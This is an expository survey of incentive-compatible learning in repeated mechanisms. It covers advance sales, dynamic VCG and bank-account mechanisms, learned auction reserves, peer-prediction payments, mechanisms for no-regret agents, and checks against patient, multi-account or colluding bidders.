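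| Repeated-refusal searches of Mohri and Muñoz Medina and Drutsa | One buyer who discounts and whose value never changes | Few profitable lies, all at prices near the value | log T · log log T, or log log T | Can lose a constant share of revenue if the value changes |

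## What changes when type distributions are known or can be estimated

The earlier guarantees that hold for any sequence of types have two limitations. The planner can only aim to match the best single mechanism in Π, and patient agents make learning slow or impossible. A planner who knows the distribution of types can aim to outperform that mechanism, and may earn more from patient agents than from impatient ones.

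### Selling every item in advance

Suppose a buyer's value for each day's item is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the seller knows this. A posted price p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) a day on average. The seller's best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4. The buyer gains 1/8 a day on average, and another 1/8 is lost because the item goes unsold on half the days.

The seller can instead offer all the items together before the first day. Over 10,000 days, the buyer expects them to be worth 5,000 in total, so she accepts a price of 4,900. The seller earns 0.49 a day, almost twice what it would earn with the best posted price. Its regret against that price, as defined in the earlier sections, is about −2,400.

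The offer works even if the buyer already knows all her future values, because high and low daily values average out. Her total value has a standard deviation of about 29, so the probability that it falls below 4,900 is about 3 in 10,000.

The sale depends on the buyer's patience. If she discounts future value by a factor of 0.9 a day, she would pay at most 5 for the entire run. The seller could offer her each item a day ahead for almost 0.45, but only if she doesn't yet know what it will be worth to her.

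It also depends on her value changing from day to day. If she draws one value and keeps it, the 10,000 items are worth 10,000 times that value. A price of 5,000 for all of them then sells half the time and earns 1/4 a day on average, the same as posting 1/2 each day. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014) proves more generally that if bidders' values stay fixed and the seller knows the distribution, and it meets a standard regularity condition, no mechanism beats a second-price auction with a constant reserve.

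When values change from day to day, there is no upper limit on how much a seller can gain by linking the days. Suppose an item is worth at least x with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 to 1,000. Every price in that range earns 1 a day on average, but the average value is 1 + ln 1,000, or about 7.9, and the seller can collect nearly all of it by selling in advance.

### When the distribution is wrong

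Suppose the seller believes that values run from 0 to 1, but they run from 0 to 0.9. The 10,000 items are then worth about 4,500 to the buyer, so she refuses to pay 4,900 in advance and the seller earns nothing. The seller makes only one such offer, so it cannot learn from the mistake. Posting a price of 1/2 each day would still have earned 0.222 a day, about 1% less than the 0.225 from the best price.

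The seller could promise to post a price of 1/2 every day if the buyer refuses the advance offer. If her values run from 0 to 1, refusing then gains her 1/8 a day, so she will accept the offer only if it costs less than 3/8 a day. At 0.37 a day, she accepts and the seller earns 0.37, about a quarter less than the offer would have earned without the promise. If her values run from 0 to 0.9, she refuses and the seller earns 0.222. The promise has to be binding, because a buyer who expects a better offer later will refuse the first one.

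### How the two settings differ

| | Arbitrary types | Types from a known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner assumes | Bounded utilities and a bound on long-sightedness α | How likely each agent's types are, now and later |
| What truthfulness means | Truth is best for every sequence of types, if the others are truthful (NIC) | Truth is best on average over future types, and under BNIC also over the others' current types |
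| What the planner is compared with | The best fixed mechanism in Π, chosen with all true types known | The best mechanism for someone who knows the distribution but not the draws, often including mechanisms that link rounds |
| What patience does | Raises regret, to at least T/4 for a seller who posts prices to one buyer with α = T | Lets the planner link rounds and earn more |

A planner without a distribution cannot usefully be compared with someone who knows every type in advance and can use any rule. That person would charge the buyer her exact value each day, and no learner could come close to that. Knowing a distribution gives the planner a target between this impossible one and the best fixed price.

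The planner can still raise its target by enlarging Π. A seller could offer weekly passes and treat each week as one round, with the buyer's total value for the week as her type. If daily values happen to be uniform and the buyer knows her values for the week in advance, the best price for a pass is about 2.7, which earns about 0.33 a day, compared with 0.25 for the best daily price. The learner then competes with the best fixed pass price on any sequence, but has only a seventh as many rounds to learn from.

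### Charging agents for their effect on others

The advance sale maximises revenue from one buyer, while the dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki maximises the total value to all agents. In each round, the planner makes the choice that maximises this total over the whole future. Each agent then pays the amount by which today's choice reduces what the others could get from today onwards if she were absent.

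Suppose Rosa and Tom want the same machine on each of two days. It is worth 5 a day to Rosa. To Tom it is worth either 8 or 0 a day, with equal probability, and he can find out which only by using it.

- If Rosa gets the machine first, she should also have it on day two, because Tom's expected value is only 4. The total is 10.
- If Tom gets it first, he expects a value of 4. On day two he keeps it if it is worth 8 to him, and otherwise Rosa gets it. Day two is worth 6.5 on average, so the total is 10.5.

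Tom therefore goes first, even though Rosa values the machine more that day. Without Tom, Rosa would have got 10 over the two days. Giving him the first day leaves her with at most 5, so he pays 5 for it. On day two he pays another 5 if he keeps the machine. His expected gain is 4 − 5 + ½ × 3 = 0.5, which is what he adds to the expected total. Because each agent's expected gain equals what she adds, she does best when the planner maximizes the expected total, which requires truthful reports.

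Running a separate second-price auction each day would not be truthful. Rosa would bid only 3.5 on day one, because she gains more on day two if Tom has already tried the machine and found that it does not suit him.

Bergemann and Välimäki show that, after every history, every agent still finds it worthwhile to report truthfully and stay in the mechanism. If preferences are diverse enough, no other efficient mechanism has both properties and also stops charging agents who no longer affect any decision. Even so, Tom can end up worse off than if he had never taken part, because he may pay 5 for a machine that turns out to be worthless to him. The mechanism may also raise little money. A single buyer, for example, gets every item free because nobody else is made worse off when she receives it.

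The planner has to know that Tom's chance is one half. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) calls this a strong assumption, since the seller needs to know exactly how the market evolves and the bidders need to know their values ahead of time. In the paper, the seller learns how the market evolves while running the auctions.

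The seller keeps each allocation rule for a while before judging it, because the market takes time to settle after a change. It also keeps trying all the possible allocations, partly so that a dishonest bidder cannot trap it in a bad state of the market. In the long run, the average loss is with high probability as small as the seller likes, and truth-telling is approximately optimal. The proof assumes that, whatever the seller does, the market can move from any state to any other in a single round with at least some fixed positive probability. Few real markets meet this condition.

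### Knowing today's distribution but not tomorrow's

An advertising platform can often use the site, the device and the user's location to predict what a page view is worth to an advertiser, but it cannot predict which page views will arrive next week. *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2020) studies a seller in this position. An adversary chooses the distribution of buyers' values for every period in advance, and the seller and buyers learn each distribution when its period begins. A *non-clairvoyant* mechanism uses only the distributions seen so far, while a *clairvoyant* one uses them all from the start.

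Mirrokni and colleagues also require that a truthful buyer's total payment never exceed her total value, however her values turn out. This rules out the advance sale, which can leave an unlucky buyer with a loss. The seller can instead keep a *bank account* for each buyer that records her gains so far, and charge a fee against it. Here is a simplified version for one buyer with uniform values.

1. On day one, her balance is zero and the price is 1/2. She reports a value of 0.9, pays 0.5, and the seller credits her account with her gain of 0.4.
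2. On day two, the seller takes a fee of 0.375 from her and gives her the item free. The item is worth 0.5 on average, so her expected gain is 0.125, as it was on day one. The seller earns 0.375 instead of 0.25.
3. Suppose the second item is worth only 0.1 to her. Her balance is now 0.4 − 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.125, so the fee on day three can be at most 0.125. The seller takes that fee and sets a price of 0.293, which again leaves her an expected gain of 0.125. It expects to earn 0.33.

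The buyer's expected gain each day does not depend on her balance, so she cannot benefit from lying to change her balance. Each fee is at most her balance, so she never pays more in total than the items were worth to her. However, she has to accept each day's fee before she knows what that day's item is worth to her. After learning that the second item was worth 0.1, she would rather have stopped after day one.

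The seller can also leave the buyer a smaller gain. If it sets her expected gain at 0.02 a day, it has to start with a price of 0.8, which earns only 0.16 a day. But her balance grows over time, and once it covers a fee of 0.48, the seller earns 0.48 a day.

Mirrokni and colleagues prove that bank accounts lose nothing. For any mechanism that meets their two conditions, some bank account mechanism earns at least as much. They then measure how much a seller loses by not knowing the future:

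| Setting | Share of the best clairvoyant revenue that a non-clairvoyant seller can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Two periods, several buyers | 1/2, and no mechanism can guarantee more |
| Any number of periods, one buyer | At least 1/3 |
| Any number of periods, several buyers | At least 1/5 |
| Many periods, values bounded and averages not close to zero | Nearly all |

Even a fifth can exceed what the best separate auction in each period would earn, since the revenue gap between linked and separate auctions has no upper limit. The mechanism for several buyers sells 1/5 of each item through the best auction for that period's distribution and 2/5 through a plain second-price auction, and uses the bank balances to allocate the remaining 2/5.

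This design doesn't need to know the distributions of future days, but it does need the current day's distribution to be exact. Suppose again that values actually run from 0 to 0.9. A day with the fee of 0.375 is then worth 0.075 to the buyer, while a day at a price of 1/2 is worth 0.089, so she prefers an empty account. On day one she can report 0.5 instead of 0.9, which gets her the item at the same price and leaves her balance at zero. Because the lie doesn't reduce her payoff on day one, even a tiny error in the distribution is enough to make it worthwhile.

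*Dynamic Mechanism Design in the Field* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2017) lists this sensitivity and the complexity of such mechanisms among the reasons why sellers have not widely adopted them. *Robust Pricing in Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Deng, Lahaie and Mirrokni, 2019) makes the same point about sellers who are still learning what their buyers' values depend on.

### Learning the best single-round auction

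A seller who does not know the distribution can estimate it from bids, which brings back the incentive to manipulate. The usual target in this case is the optimal auction for one round, which Roger Myerson derived in 1981. It converts each bidder's value v into a *virtual value*,

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where F is the distribution of the bidder's values and f is its density. With one item, the bidder with the highest virtual value wins if that value is positive, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If Rosa's values are uniform from 0 to 1 and Tom's from 0 to 2, their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. Rosa then wins with a value of 0.8 against Tom's 1.2, which forces Tom to bid higher.

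*Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) shows how to learn this auction when each bidder appears at most k times and draws a new value each time. The seller keeps a noisy record of past bids, in blocks of rounds like those of Huang and colleagues, and runs Myerson's auction as if that record were the true distribution. Each round's auction is exactly truthful given the record, and the noise limits how much a bidder can gain in later rounds by misreporting.

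If values lie between 0 and 1 and the privacy level is φ (below 1), no bidder can gain more than kφ(2 + 1/T) over the whole run by lying when the others are truthful. The average loss of revenue per round, apart from rounding, is of order

$$n^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{T\varphi}\right)$$

for n bidders, ignoring logarithmic factors. To keep the possible gain below some fixed amount, the seller has to shrink φ in proportion to 1/k, so total regret grows as √T + k. This is better than the √(kT) that the exact scheme has for agents who appear k times. But the revenue bound assumes truthful bids, and truth-telling is only approximately optimal, so bidders may still tell large lies that cost them nothing.

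The logarithmic factors and constants are also large. Suppose there are two bidders, each appears at most ten times, the seller rounds bids down to the nearest hundredth, and the gain from lying is at most 0.02. The revenue guarantee is then useful only after more than a trillion rounds.

A second algorithm keeps bids close to values in an exact equilibrium. Like Huang and colleagues' method for many bidders, it randomises each round's auction as well as the record of bids, and it occasionally switches to a strictly truthful auction. The proof assumes that the distribution of equilibrium bids changes little from one round to the next, which constrains the bidders' behaviour as well as their values.

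Its revenue guarantee for J items is much weaker. The loss per round includes the terms J ln n/φ and J^(2/3)(12kφ)^(1/3), and neither shrinks as T grows. With three or more bidders, values between 0 and 1 and φ below 1, the first term alone exceeds J, the most that J items can earn. Huh and Kandasamy compare their regret with this second bound. The comparison with the first algorithm is less one-sided, although that algorithm's incentive guarantee is weaker than theirs.

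### Setting each bidder's price from her rivals' bids

If bidders' values come from the same distribution, the seller can learn about Rosa from Tom's bids. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh 2020, a later paper with the same title as their 2014 one) begins with a seller who instead sets one reserve price for both bidders, choosing the price that would have earned the most on all recent bids. The seller offers one item per round, and the two bidders have uniform values. If both bid truthfully, the reserve settles at 1/2.

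One bidder can lower the reserve to 0.378 by bidding 0.378 whenever her value is between 0.378 and 0.667. Her average gain per round then rises from 0.083 to 0.109, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.383. With no reserve, the revenue would be 0.333, so one dishonest bidder removes about 40% of the benefit of having a reserve.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh set each bidder's reserve using only the other bidders' bids, so her own bids cannot lower it. They offer the item only to the highest bidder, so if her bid is below her reserve, nobody gets the item.

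The second change prevents overbidding because a bidder gains nothing from removing a rival if only the highest bidder can win. Suppose the seller instead removed everyone who bid below their reserve and sold to the highest bidder left. One bidder could then bid 1 whenever her value was above 1/2, which would drive the other's reserve up to 1 and eliminate him from every auction. Her average gain would rise by half, from 1/12 to 1/8.

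With these changes, truth-telling is an equilibrium even for bidders who take part in every round and do not discount the future. The seller does not need to impose a penalty or add noise to the learner. Over T rounds, the seller's loss relative to the best single-round auction is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a standard class of distributions that includes the uniform and the normal.

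The distribution matters only for revenue. Suppose a crate is always worth $10 to Rosa and $5 to Tom. Each still does best by being truthful if the other is, but Rosa's reserve is $5, so the dairy earns $5 a day instead of the $10 it would earn with a fixed reserve of $10. Small differences between bidders reduce revenue only slightly, because the loss grows with the square of the difference. If one bidder's values run from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.1 to 1.1, the seller loses about 0.5% of the best possible revenue. If the second range is 0.3 to 1.3, the loss is 3.9%.

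The earlier warnings about collusion and about rivals who react still apply, because Tom's bids set Rosa's price.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh also give a learned version of the advance sale. For the first N rounds, the seller runs second-price auctions with no reserve. It then uses the other bidders' bids to estimate how much each bidder gains from an average auction. In each later round, before a bidder learns her value, the seller charges her an entrance fee slightly below this estimate.

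Two bidders with uniform values each gain 1/6 a round on average. After 10,000 learning rounds, the seller sets the fee about 0.043 below its estimate of that gain, so that it does not drive out honest bidders by mistake. It then earns about 0.58 a round, compared with 0.417 for the best single-round auction. If a bidder refuses to pay, the seller enters bids for her from a randomly chosen learning round, so her rivals gain little by pricing her out. Truth-telling is only approximately optimal. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh acknowledge that current advertising markets do not easily allow up-front payments.

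### Learning what agents believe

In the auctions above, each round is truthful even if the seller's estimate is poor, but in other problems truthfulness depends on the distribution. Han and colleagues study a planner who pays N agents to label pictures and sees the correct labels only during a warm-up period. Looking at a picture takes effort, so an agent may guess instead.

The planner can pay two agents for agreeing. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show tigers, each agent who looks is right 90% of the time, and looking takes effort worth 0.1. Two honest agents agree on 82% of pictures. If each receives 5/32 for agreeing and loses 5/32 for disagreeing, an honest agent earns 0.64 × 5/32 = 0.1 on average, which covers her effort. On average, guessing earns nothing, and looking at the picture and then lying loses 0.1 before counting the effort.

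This payment is the lowest possible, but it fails if the agents are less accurate than assumed. If they are right only 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pictures and each earns 0.056 for honest work, which is too little to keep them looking at the pictures. Paying 1 for agreement and charging 1 for disagreement works for any shared accuracy above about 66%, but it costs 0.64 per label when accuracy is 90%.

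The planner therefore starts with generous payments and reduces them as it learns. It has three steps:

1. During the warm-up, it buys correct labels from an expert and pays agents for matching them.
2. It estimates from the reports how likely each agent's partner is to see each label, given what she sees herself.
3. It chooses payments that keep honest work optimal for every distribution close to the estimate. It repeats steps 2 and 3 in periods that double in length, and the margin for error shrinks as the data accumulate.

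Regret, the amount paid beyond the agents' cost of effort, is of order N√T up to logarithmic factors, and honesty is optimal in every round with high probability. Han and colleagues prove that no scheme with such a guarantee can achieve regret below order N√T in the worst case. The planner has to learn the agents' beliefs from data, and some sets of beliefs that require different payments are hard to tell apart.

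The warm-up can still be expensive. In the simulation, with three agents and a million pictures, it lasted about 100,000 rounds. Expert labels, at the simulated price of 3 each, cost about 300,000 in total, a third of what the agents' effort cost over the whole run. Honest work was the best choice in all 1,000 simulated runs. The simulated agents were always honest, so this tests the payments and not how people respond to them.

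The result also assumes that agents care only about the current round. A patient agent could profit by appearing less accurate than she is. In the example with cats and tigers, she could reverse one report in eight, which would lower the agreement rate from 82% to 74%. A planner who took this rate at face value would raise the payment from 0.156 to 0.208 to keep her working. If she then reported honestly, she would earn 0.133 per picture for work that costs her 0.1. The false reports would cost her about 0.025 per picture, and the higher payment would then bring her a profit of about 0.033 per picture for twice as long.

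## When agents cannot be assumed to play an equilibrium

The schemes described so far rely on each agent finding her best plan for the whole run, usually given that the others follow theirs. Some designs require only that an agent learns reasonably well from experience, or that she responds sensibly to the current offer, and they still allow events to arrive in any order.

Much of this work concerns a different unknown. The baker's value is unknown only to the dairy, but in the model from *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020), neither side knows the *state*, a fact about the world, until the round is over.

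In their example, a company develops one drug after another. It designs a trial for each drug, and a regulator approves or rejects the drug after seeing the design and the result. Later both learn whether the drug was good. The regulator wants to decide correctly, and the company wants its drugs approved.

Suppose a third of the drugs are good and both sides know it. Without a trial, the regulator rejects everything. With a fully accurate trial, she approves a third. The company does best with a trial that passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. A drug that passes is then equally likely to be good or bad, so she may as well approve it, and she approves two thirds of all drugs.

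Economists normally assume that the two sides share such a prior. Camara and colleagues drop this assumption and let the qualities follow any sequence. They compare the company's approvals with those it would have earned by using the best single trial throughout, allowing for how the regulator would have behaved under that trial. Regret in this line of work is usually an average per round.

### Why ordinary low regret is not enough

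The company cannot achieve low regret against a regulator who behaves arbitrarily, so the model has to restrict her behavior. A natural restriction is that she has low *external regret*, meaning that no fixed response to each trial would have served her much better than what she did.

This is too weak if the regulator knows more than the company. Suppose 100 of 300 drugs are good, trials A and B both reveal nothing, and she can tell good drugs from bad by other means. If the company always uses A, she rejects everything and is right 200 times. If it always uses B, she approves exactly the good drugs and is right 300 times.

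Rejecting everything is the best fixed response to A, so the regulator has no external regret in either case. But a company that chose A gets 100 fewer approvals than it would have with B. Choosing B would not be safe either, because another regulator might treat the two trials the opposite way. Camara and colleagues prove that for every scheme the company could use, there is some regulator with no external regret, and some sequence of drugs, for which the company's regret does not vanish. Such a regulator can meet the no-regret standard while still doing much less well than she could.

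Their remedy is *counterfactual internal regret*. Let $r_t$ be the agent's response in round t, and let $u_t(r)$ be the utility that a response r would have given her under that round's policy (here, the trial) and state. Let $I_t$ list the policy the planner chose, her response to it, and the responses she would have given in that round under each fixed policy. Then

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \max_h \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( u_t(h(I_t)) - u_t(r_t) \big),$$

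where h is any rule that turns $I_t$ into a response. In the example, what she would have done under B separates the 100 good drugs from the rest. Under A she could have used the same knowledge to approve those 100, so her counterfactual internal regret is 100/300, or 1/3. Low counterfactual internal regret therefore requires her to use whatever she knows under every policy, and not only under the ones she likes.

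### Forecasts in place of a prior

The company's scheme repeats four steps:

1. It forecasts the probability of each state from the past states alone.
2. It treats the forecast as a shared prior and picks the policy that does best if the agent may choose any response within some margin ε of her optimum.
3. The agent sees the policy and responds.
4. The state becomes public, and the company updates its forecasting method.

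The forecasts must be *calibrated*. For example, of the drugs the company gave a one-third chance of being good, about a third must turn out good. A randomised forecaster can achieve this for any sequence of states.

The margin in step 2 protects the company when the regulator's options are nearly tied. With the trial that passes half of the bad drugs, the regulator decides 200 of 300 drugs correctly whether she follows the results or rejects everything. If the trial passes only 40% of the bad drugs, she decides 220 correctly by following it. The company gets 180 approvals instead of 200, but the regulator now has a reason to follow the trial.

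The scheme works because, if the agent knows no more than the company, the rounds with the same $I_t$ together resemble a single round in which both sides share a correct prior and the agent responds nearly optimally. She gives nearly the same response in all of these rounds, and low counterfactual internal regret means that this response is nearly optimal for the states that occurred in them. Because she knows no more than the company, its calibrated forecasts also match the frequency of those states. The same reasoning gives a limit on how well any fixed policy could have done.

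The scheme uses past states but ignores past responses. The regulator cannot change future trials by rejecting today's drug, so she has no reason to sacrifice accuracy now for better trials later, however patient she is. The bounds do not depend on long-sightedness α.

If the agent is no better informed than the planner, and the game meets some technical conditions, the planner's regret per round is at most of order

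$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\big(\text{the agent's CIR} + \text{the forecast error}\big).$$

The forecast error shrinks very slowly because the planner must calibrate every forecast on a grid of probability distributions. If the agent's own regret is negligible and there are two states, the best choice of grid and ε in the formula makes the bound shrink as about $T^{-1/16}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes $10^{16}$ times as many rounds. With ten states, the bound shrinks as about $T^{-1/80}$.

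If the agent may be better informed, the guarantee is even weaker, because the regret may not vanish. In the drug example, where a third of the drugs are good, the company can protect itself only by running a fully accurate trial every time. It then gets a third of the drugs approved instead of two thirds, and the bound on its regret approaches 1/3 per drug.

### Fewer forecasts to get right

Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, observe that forecasts matter only through the policy the planner chooses and the action it expects in response. The planner therefore does not need full calibration, only forecasts that are right on average over the rounds in which they lead to a given policy and expected action.

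With ten states and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible forecasts to calibrate. With ten policies and four actions, the planner of Collina and colleagues has to check only 80 conditions. It also recommends an action each round, which the agent may ignore. For $|Y|$ states, $|P_0|$ fixed policies to compete with and $|A|$ actions, regret per round is at most of order

$$|Y| \sqrt{\frac{|P_0|\,|A|}{T}}$$

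up to logarithmic factors, plus terms for the agent's behaviour. In the example, this is about 0.06 after a million rounds, before constants.

The agent must meet two conditions. First, when rounds are grouped by policy, recommendation and action taken, she could not have gained much in any group by switching to another action throughout. Second, she must not do much better than the planner's policies and recommendations would allow, which rules out secret knowledge of the states. An agent who follows the recommendations satisfies both.

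The bound also needs an *alignment* assumption, that the agent's departures from the recommendations hurt the planner only in proportion to what she gains from them. This is a strong assumption because agents are often nearly indifferent between actions. Suppose a firm pays a worker a share of her output, and working costs her 0.1 and raises expected output from 0.2 to 0.6. At a share of 25% she is indifferent between working and not working, but the firm keeps 0.45 if she works and only 0.15 if she does not.

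Raising the share to 30% makes working better for her by 0.02, and the firm still keeps 0.42. Collina and colleagues call such a policy *stable*, because every action that would hurt the planner also lowers the agent's own payoff by a clear amount. A planner who chooses only stable policies does not need alignment in two cases. Regret per round falls as $T^{-1/8}$ for contracts that pay a fixed share of output, and as $T^{-1/10}$ for persuasion problems with two states, such as the drug trials. After a million rounds, these factors are still about 0.18 and 0.25.

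The method does not extend to every game. Collina and colleagues construct a contract problem with two policies and two actions that has no good stable policy. They also show that the condition on secret knowledge is necessary, because even in a simple contract problem an agent with good foresight can satisfy the first condition and still cause the planner regret that never vanishes.

### Many types of agent, in any order

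When a shop offers discounts to passing customers, by contrast, no state becomes public, and each customer may differ from the last. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) studies K types of customer who arrive in an arbitrary order. Each customer picks whichever of N products is best for her given today's discounts. The shop sees which product she picks but not her type, and its performance is measured against that of the best fixed discount.

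If the shop doesn't know how customers respond, its regret can grow in proportion to T. A dollar version of their example shows why. The shop earns $10 on product A, $5 on B and nothing on C. Type 1 customers choose C unless the discount on A is at least d, and type 2 customers choose B unless the discount is more than d. The threshold d is between $7.00 and $7.10, and 40% of customers are type 1.

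A discount of exactly d brings in at least $4.16 per customer on average, because type 1 switches to A and type 2 still buys B. With a smaller discount type 1 stays with C, and with a larger one type 2 also takes the discount, so the shop earns at most $3 in either case. Each sale reveals at most whether d is above or below the current discount. If d can be any number in the range, the shop can keep narrowing the range forever without hitting d, and it earns at least $1.16 less per customer than it would with d. If the shop compares itself only with discounts in whole cents, it has finitely many to learn from, but the best of them may earn far less than d.

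Liu and colleagues obtain sublinear regret in two settings. In the first, the shop knows which product each type would choose under every offer, and the only unknown is the order in which types arrive. It then needs to consider only the smallest discounts that lead some type to choose some product. Each discount corresponds to a list of K profits, one per type, and the type that arrives determines which entry applies in every list. Trying one discount therefore also gives the shop information about others.

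In the second setting, the shop knows nothing about the types, but customers' choice probabilities change gradually as the discounts change. If no discount changes by more than x, the choice probabilities change by at most Lx in total. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, and profits are scaled to at most 1.

| What the shop knows | Total regret with a discount on one product | Total regret with discounts on several products |
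|---|---|---|
| Every type's response to every offer | $\min\{\sqrt{KT \log N},\, K\sqrt{T}\}$ | $K\sqrt{T}$ |
| Only that responses change gradually, at a rate of at most L | $(LN)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$ | $L^{N/(N+2)}\, T^{(N+1)/(N+2)}$ |

For discounts on one product, Liu and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors. With five types, 20 products, L = 3 and a million customers, the two rates are about 3,900 and 39,000. The second rate in the last column is nearly useless with many products, since it grows as $T^{21/22}$ for 20 products.

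Customers in this model respond only to today's offer, so the bounds do not cover a customer who returns often and turns down small discounts to get larger ones, as the baker did with prices. Such a customer could succeed because the shop adjusts its discounts to past choices.

### What a learning agent keeps

A planner can also exploit agents that learn. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, studies a buyer who hands her decisions to a learning algorithm, as many advertisers do. Her value for the item never changes, and the seller knows which algorithm she uses.

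Suppose a crate is worth $10 to 30% of bakers and $4 to the rest, and a baker decides whether to buy using Exp3, a relative of Hedge for learners who see only the results of their own choices. The dairy first charges $7 for a while. The algorithm soon buys on most days if her value is $10, and on few days if it is $4. The dairy infers her value from this and then charges slightly less than it, and the algorithm learns to accept. On average, the dairy earns nearly the bakers' full value of $5.80 per crate. Okumura proves that a seller can do this to any algorithm with no external regret if the run is long enough.

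Algorithms that try every option and then settle on one can do even worse. The seller offers good terms until the algorithm settles on buying, then raises the price to the maximum, which is above the buyer's value.

Okumura also constructs an algorithm that protects the buyer. It tries each action on a schedule that does not depend on her value and records the terms it gets. It then looks for the best action, keeps checking that the terms have not worsened, and stops buying for good if they have. The algorithm learns at close to the best possible rate when the seller's policy is fixed. Against a seller who adapts to maximise revenue, the buyer gets at least the surplus she would get if the seller set a single price using only the distribution of values.

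In the dairy's case, that price is $4, which earns an average of $4 per crate, while a price of $10 earns $3. A baker who values a crate at $10 therefore keeps $6. If half of the bakers valued a crate at $10, the single price would be $10 and she would be guaranteed nothing. No algorithm that learns well against fixed policies can improve this guarantee for one value and distribution without worsening it for another.

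### Behavioural assumptions or truthful reports

The schemes with forecasts avoid several requirements of truthful mechanisms. Agents report nothing, and the planner needs neither a penalty for lying nor a bound on the agents' patience. When there is only one agent, she doesn't have to trust others to be honest. The planner can also make the conditions of Camara and colleagues easy to meet by publishing its forecasts, because an agent who responds optimally to them meets those conditions on average.

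In exchange, the planner must learn the state whatever the agent does. That is plausible for drug quality, but no public event reveals what a crate is worth to the baker or where a resident lives. The requirement can also fail for contracts. Camara and colleagues point out that when a worker makes an effort, both sides see whether the project succeeds but may never learn whether it would have succeeded otherwise.

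Which assumption about behaviour is reasonable also depends on the rules. For example, the baker whose dairy set prices from her past bids gained 0.5 over 100 days by bidding her true value and 74.25 by always bidding 0.25. Truthful bidding gives her zero external regret, because no fixed bid would have done better against the prices she faced. Underbidding gives her an external regret of 0.5, because she missed the first crate. A planner who assumes low regret would therefore expect truthful bids, but self-interest leads the baker to underbid.

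This is why Camara and colleagues require policies to ignore past responses. If a planner sees that agents have low regret under such a policy and then starts adjusting the rules to their responses, the planner can no longer expect the same behaviour. A theory of how agents behave under policies that do respond is, in the researchers' view, a priority for further work. Extending the method to several agents raises the same problem, because each agent's choices can affect how the others behave later. Camara and colleagues suggest that differential privacy might help when there are many agents, since it limits how much any one of them can influence the rest.

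A planner who must learn from responses can instead model the agent's patience explicitly. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies an adviser who does not know the beliefs of the person being advised. The adviser learns these beliefs through a binary search based on the person's actions, and each action affects later advice only after a delay. Misleading the adviser therefore brings little benefit to a person who discounts the future. Total regret is of order log² T, far less than in the schemes with forecasts. The result requires that the person discount future gains and that the states be independent draws from one distribution the adviser already knows.

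## Checking whether the assumptions hold in practice

Someone approving a truthful learning scheme usually gets a proof and a list of parameters, but the proof depends on assumptions about the agents and the planner that past reports cannot confirm. The examples below return to the seller with five prices, 100 million rounds, α = 10 and the nine-price lottery. The seller sets η to about 0.00000084 and runs the lottery in 0.96% of rounds. A value of 1 stands for $10.

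### Agents more patient than assumed

If a buyer's true α, her long-sightedness, is above the assumed value, she can gain more from a lie than she loses. With her other reports held fixed, her net gain is at most 16η times the difference between the two values. If her α is 30 and the assumed value is 10, the limit is 16 × 0.00000084 × 20, or about 0.00027 per lie, which is about a quarter of a cent on a $10 crate.

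This buyer can profit only by bidding one grid step ($2.50) too low, the lie that loses her the least in the lottery. Overstating her value by one step loses her three times as much, enough to deter buyers with α up to 30. Understating it by two steps loses her six times as much, enough to deter buyers with α up to 60.

The seller's loss can still be large. If every buyer values a crate at $10 and bids $7.50, the price settles at $7.50 and the seller loses a quarter of the revenue, even though no single lie gains a buyer more than a fraction of a cent. The seller gives up less by assuming a higher α from the start. Setting α to 30 raises the regret bound from 3.9% of T to 6.7%.

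A planner can test whether buyers are underbidding to lower later prices. It picks a random tenth of the buyers, promises never to pass their bids to the learner, and keeps the promise. These buyers cannot influence later prices, so bidding honestly is best for them, however patient they are. If they bid more on average than everyone else, the others are probably underbidding. If bids have a standard deviation of $3, about 14,000 independent bids in each group are enough to detect an average gap of 10 cents 80% of the time. The test fails if buyers do not believe the promise.

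### One person with several accounts

Huh and Kandasamy's α counts the rounds in which an agent appears, and the agent is the person, not the account. An advertiser who does not discount future rounds and runs 20 accounts, each bidding 50 times, has an α of 1,000, but a planner who counts by account would set it to 50.

If Rosa bids from k accounts in the same round, she can lie from one of them, incur one penalty, and get lower prices on all k. The planner must then multiply her α by k.

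For some mechanisms a larger α does not help, because truthful reporting fails within the round. Suppose four users share 12 processors equally and each needs four. Each gets three, and nobody can finish. If one user opens a second account and requests two processors through each, an equal split gives her all four. In the clinic example, a second account removes the penalty. Ben can report his true home from one account and a false one from the other, then use the truthful account when the council restricts each account to the clinic nearest its reported home.

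The usual signs that one agent controls several accounts are shared payment details and accounts that always arrive together. The most reliable protection is to tie each account to something hard to duplicate, such as a business registration or a verified address.

### Groups who coordinate

NIC covers only lies by a single agent. A ring of k buyers who share their gains is like one buyer with k accounts, since one member can lie and all of them benefit. With posted prices, no group can gain within a round by lying. The honesty proof therefore extends to rings of up to k members who discount future gains at the same rate, provided the planner replaces α with kα. The minimised regret bound grows with the square root of k, so protecting against rings of nine would raise it from 3.9% of T to 11.6%.

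In a single-item auction, a bidding ring can also gain immediately, whatever the value of λ, because the winner pays less when the losing members withdraw their bids.

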